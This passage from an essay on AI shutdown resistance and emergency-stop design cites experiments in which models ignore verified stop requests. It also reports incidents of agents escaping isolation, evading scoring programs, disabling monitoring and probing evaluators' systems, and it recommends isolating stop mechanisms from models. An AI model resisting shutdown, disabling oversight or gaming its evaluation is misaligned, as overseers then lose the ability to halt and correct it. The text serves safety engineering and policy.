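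*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is more sceptical, noting that most of the results for 12 of the 13 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It accepts that some leading systems may already resist shutdown in some situations, but questions whether this is enough to predict that future systems would resist when doing so would cause a catastrophe.

The most recent results show that resistance is fairly rare, at least when models can check who is asking. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents at work and gave seven models a tool for verifying the request's digital signature. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers.

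Before adding the signature check, the researchers had run the same requests as plain text. They had also planted false stop requests in files and data that the agents read, to see whether an outsider could stop them:

| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Stopped on a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
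| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

All the figures in the table come from the command-line tasks. The three models that were easiest to stop with false requests (Gemini, Grok and GPT-5.6 Sol) were also among the four that most reliably obeyed real ones without a signature check. Perez cites a case outside the laboratory in which an agent shut itself down and gave up its administrator rights because a stranger had copied its owner's display name. A model that has to judge stop requests itself can therefore obey a false one or ignore a real one, much as a mechanical interlock can trip needlessly or fail to trip when it should.

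Signature checks don't prevent every failure to comply. In the sessions with developers, about 61% of the failures came after the tool had confirmed that the request was real. In one case, Kimi verified a shutdown request and then asked for a delay because it had finished a repair but not submitted it. Even a low failure rate could matter when many agents are running. The July incident involved about 1,200 agents and two models, one of which was GPT-5.6 Sol. At that model's rate of 0.3%, about four of the agents would have ignored a request to stop.

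The programming and command-line tests only replayed recorded work and did not carry out the models' commands. Most of the models that failed to comply carried on with the task, which is very different from attacking a switch. The earlier experiments used contrived situations, and the models often suspected they were being tested. In more realistic scenarios that Perez cites, resisting shutdown was one of the least common forms of misbehaviour, at about 16%. None of these figures measures how often a model would resist shutdown in normal use.

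Perez also treats the July incident as evidence that resistance to shutdown has spread beyond experiments, which seems to go too far. The agents broke out of their isolation and tried to get around the program that scored them, but OpenAI has not reported that they tried to prevent a shutdown. Agents at OpenAI have since disabled monitoring during routine work. That is closer to resisting shutdown, but it did not affect the shutdown mechanism itself. In AISI's tests of cheating, a model facing an impossible task tried to reach the systems that were evaluating it, which set off a security alert but did no damage.

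The reason a model interferes with a shutdown may not matter much to an engineer designing an emergency stop. An agent that restarts a cancelled job because it treats the cancellation as a fault could do as much harm as one that acts to keep itself running.

### Keeping the stop out of the model's reach

The evidence is strong enough that a laboratory should not rely on a stop that works only if the model cooperates, or that runs on systems the model can change. A better design is possible because, as Perez explains, a model's output does nothing until an ordinary program acts on it, for example by sending an email or running a command. Engineers can stop that program by closing its account or cutting its connections, whatever the model produces.

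Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave similar advice on 20 August 2026 in its interim guidance on AI agents. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* quotes it as saying that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt agents immediately. Ending the agent's process may not be enough, so the NCSC also wants controls that quickly restrict its network access and cut the link between the agent and the model behind it.

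Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, adds that the agent, its supporting systems and the model should run separately where possible. This makes it harder for an agent that has taken over its own environment to reach the rest. The NCSC also warns organisations not to rely only on safeguards built into the model. It recommends protecting logs from alteration and giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, which makes it easier to revoke one agent's access without disturbing the others.

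The non-binding guidance is for organisations that build environments for agents. Applying it to a training cluster means checking whether an agent could use any account it holds to undo a stop, for example through the scheduler or the management network.

Barring agents from all these systems would be simplest, but OpenAI's agents already help to monitor training runs. A laboratory could instead let an agent stop a run but not let it restart the run, change the monitoring rules or create accounts. An agent that misused this power could cause only a spurious trip, which costs relatively little on a cluster. At least one way of stopping the run, such as the main disconnect for a rack, should require a person on site.

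People are harder to isolate from an AI agent. An agent that can send messages might persuade an engineer that an alarm was false, or pose as a colleague who had already dealt with it. This is a reason to make overriding a shutdown harder, by requiring the person who approves a restart to speak directly to the responders and check logs the agent could not have edited.

The NCSC also suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people are watching. OpenAI's two slow stops both happened on Sundays. The alert on 19 July came at 5:03 am in San Francisco, where the company is based. On 20 September, somebody acknowledged the alert within three minutes, so a lack of staff cannot fully explain that delay.

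### Pressure, inspectors and accident records

AI laboratories face similar pressures to industrial plants. Bayer's operators overrode the interlock when the company was running low on methomyl, and a laboratory may be racing a competitor to release a model. Idle chips are also expensive, which gives engineers a reason to doubt an alarm. However, accelerators can usually switch to other work, whereas a closed chemical unit produces nothing, so a strict rule on restarting costs a laboratory less than it seems.

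An emergency stop may go unused even when it is easy to use. Perez describes a man who became trapped at the foot of an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. An engineer who has to stop a colleague's expensive run has more reason to hesitate than those riders, who had no production target to meet. The engineer may need an explicit promise that nobody will be punished for a false alarm.

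Nuclear power has outside checks on this kind of pressure. Senior reactor operators hold personal licences, the NRC has long stationed its own inspectors at plants, and plants must report significant events to it. No government licenses the engineers who watch training runs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC advised organisations in May 2026 to decide before deployment who can stop an agent and who reviews incidents, but the organisations choose those people themselves.

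Outside testers have less secure access than nuclear inspectors do. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that in September, President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with AISI until American laboratories had tested them. Britain has since worked with the White House to keep its access. Even with access, testing a finished model would reveal little about how a laboratory handles its alarms. Perez proposes giving regulators and independent evaluators a right to the evidence they need to judge whether a stop is necessary.

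TechRadar reported in October that the laboratories had not been punished for failing to contain their agents, although OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity. California has since sued OpenAI. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, expects the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to include rules on reporting AI incidents.

A shared record would let laboratories learn from one another's mistakes. Formosa's plant in Illinois failed to learn even from those of a sister plant. Perez examined about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In about 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. In cases involving agents where a stop was possible but absent, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system, not the authority. Two language models classified the cases, so the exact figures deserve some caution.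 The database is no substitute for a legal duty to report near misses and overrides.

Competing laboratories could still have such a duty. Song and colleagues point out that Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information, because accidents hurt the whole industry. Laboratories could share reports of false alarms and failed stops without revealing how they train their models.

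The lack of outside checks is a reason to make the shutdown harder to override. A second person at the company should examine any decision to continue if nobody outside it will.

### Would strict rules block useful research?

The main objection to comparing AI laboratories with industrial plants is that the laboratories have done much less harm so far. The explosion at Formosa killed five workers, while the incidents at OpenAI led to stolen credentials and repair work. Regulation may also slow AI development, according to TechRadar, which notes that the Trump administration fears losing its lead to China.

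The reply has some force for minor alarms. If a real emergency would do $1 million of harm instead of $100 million, the threshold for the $225,000 stop in the earlier example rises from 0.225% to

225,000 / 1,000,000 = 22.5%.

Engineers could then reasonably dismiss most alerts after a quick look. If a laboratory required two signatures for every alert, staff would probably start signing without reading. It makes more sense to reserve the strict procedure for alarms that could involve outside systems, stolen weights or the emergency stop.

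Safety researchers also need some freedom to remove safeguards. AISI tested Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off to find out what the model could do, and researchers who study resistance to shutdown have to give a model the chance to resist. A rule that no one may ever disable a monitor would make such work impossible.

A bypass procedure is meant for this situation. Researchers could disable a particular safeguard for a named experiment and a fixed period, with the network physically disconnected to compensate. OpenAI had a good reason to leave off many safeguards in the July tests, but the isolation that should have compensated for their absence failed.

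The small amount of harm so far is also weak evidence about future harm, because the models are becoming more capable. A laboratory that waits for a serious accident before writing its procedure will not have one to follow when that accident happens.

### What laboratories have published about overrides

Perez compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with Microsoft's responsible AI standard and found that none of them provides for halting a model that is already running. A framework without a rule for stopping a model is unlikely to have one for overriding the stop. OpenAI has gone further in separate announcements since July, which the table compares with the elements of a sound bypass procedure. "Not found" means that no published rule was found, though a laboratory may well have unpublished internal rules.

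| Element | Status | OpenAI's closest measure |
|---|---|---|
| A specific reason and a narrow scope | Not found | None for dismissing an alert |
| An assessment of the danger beforehand | Planned | A written argument that each category of workload has adequate monitoring |
| Approval by a named person, preferably not the one asking | Planned | Defined rights to approve the restoration of work |
| A compensating measure | Published | Some paused work resumed under stronger controls |
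| A time limit on the override | Not found | The 30-minute rule limits the delay before a pause, not an override |
| An indication that everyone can see | Not found | A planned automatic stop for unmonitored work would partly replace it |
| A record of every override | Not found | Reports on individual incidents |
| A manual stop that still works | Published | Responders may end the experiments concerned |
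| A check before normal work resumes | Published | Confirmed fixes and further tests after the second pause |
| A separate rule for emergencies | Not found | None |

OpenAI's published measures mostly concern stopping a run and making it safe to resume. Most of the gaps concern cases where someone decides an alarm is false and lets the run continue, as the on-call staff did on 27 June.

A time limit and a record would be the easiest missing safeguards to add, because neither would delay experiments. If suppressing a monitor's alerts had required an entry in a log that agents could not edit, and the suppression had expired after an hour, the agent that silenced a monitor during routine engineering work would have had to ask again, and a person would have had a chance to notice.
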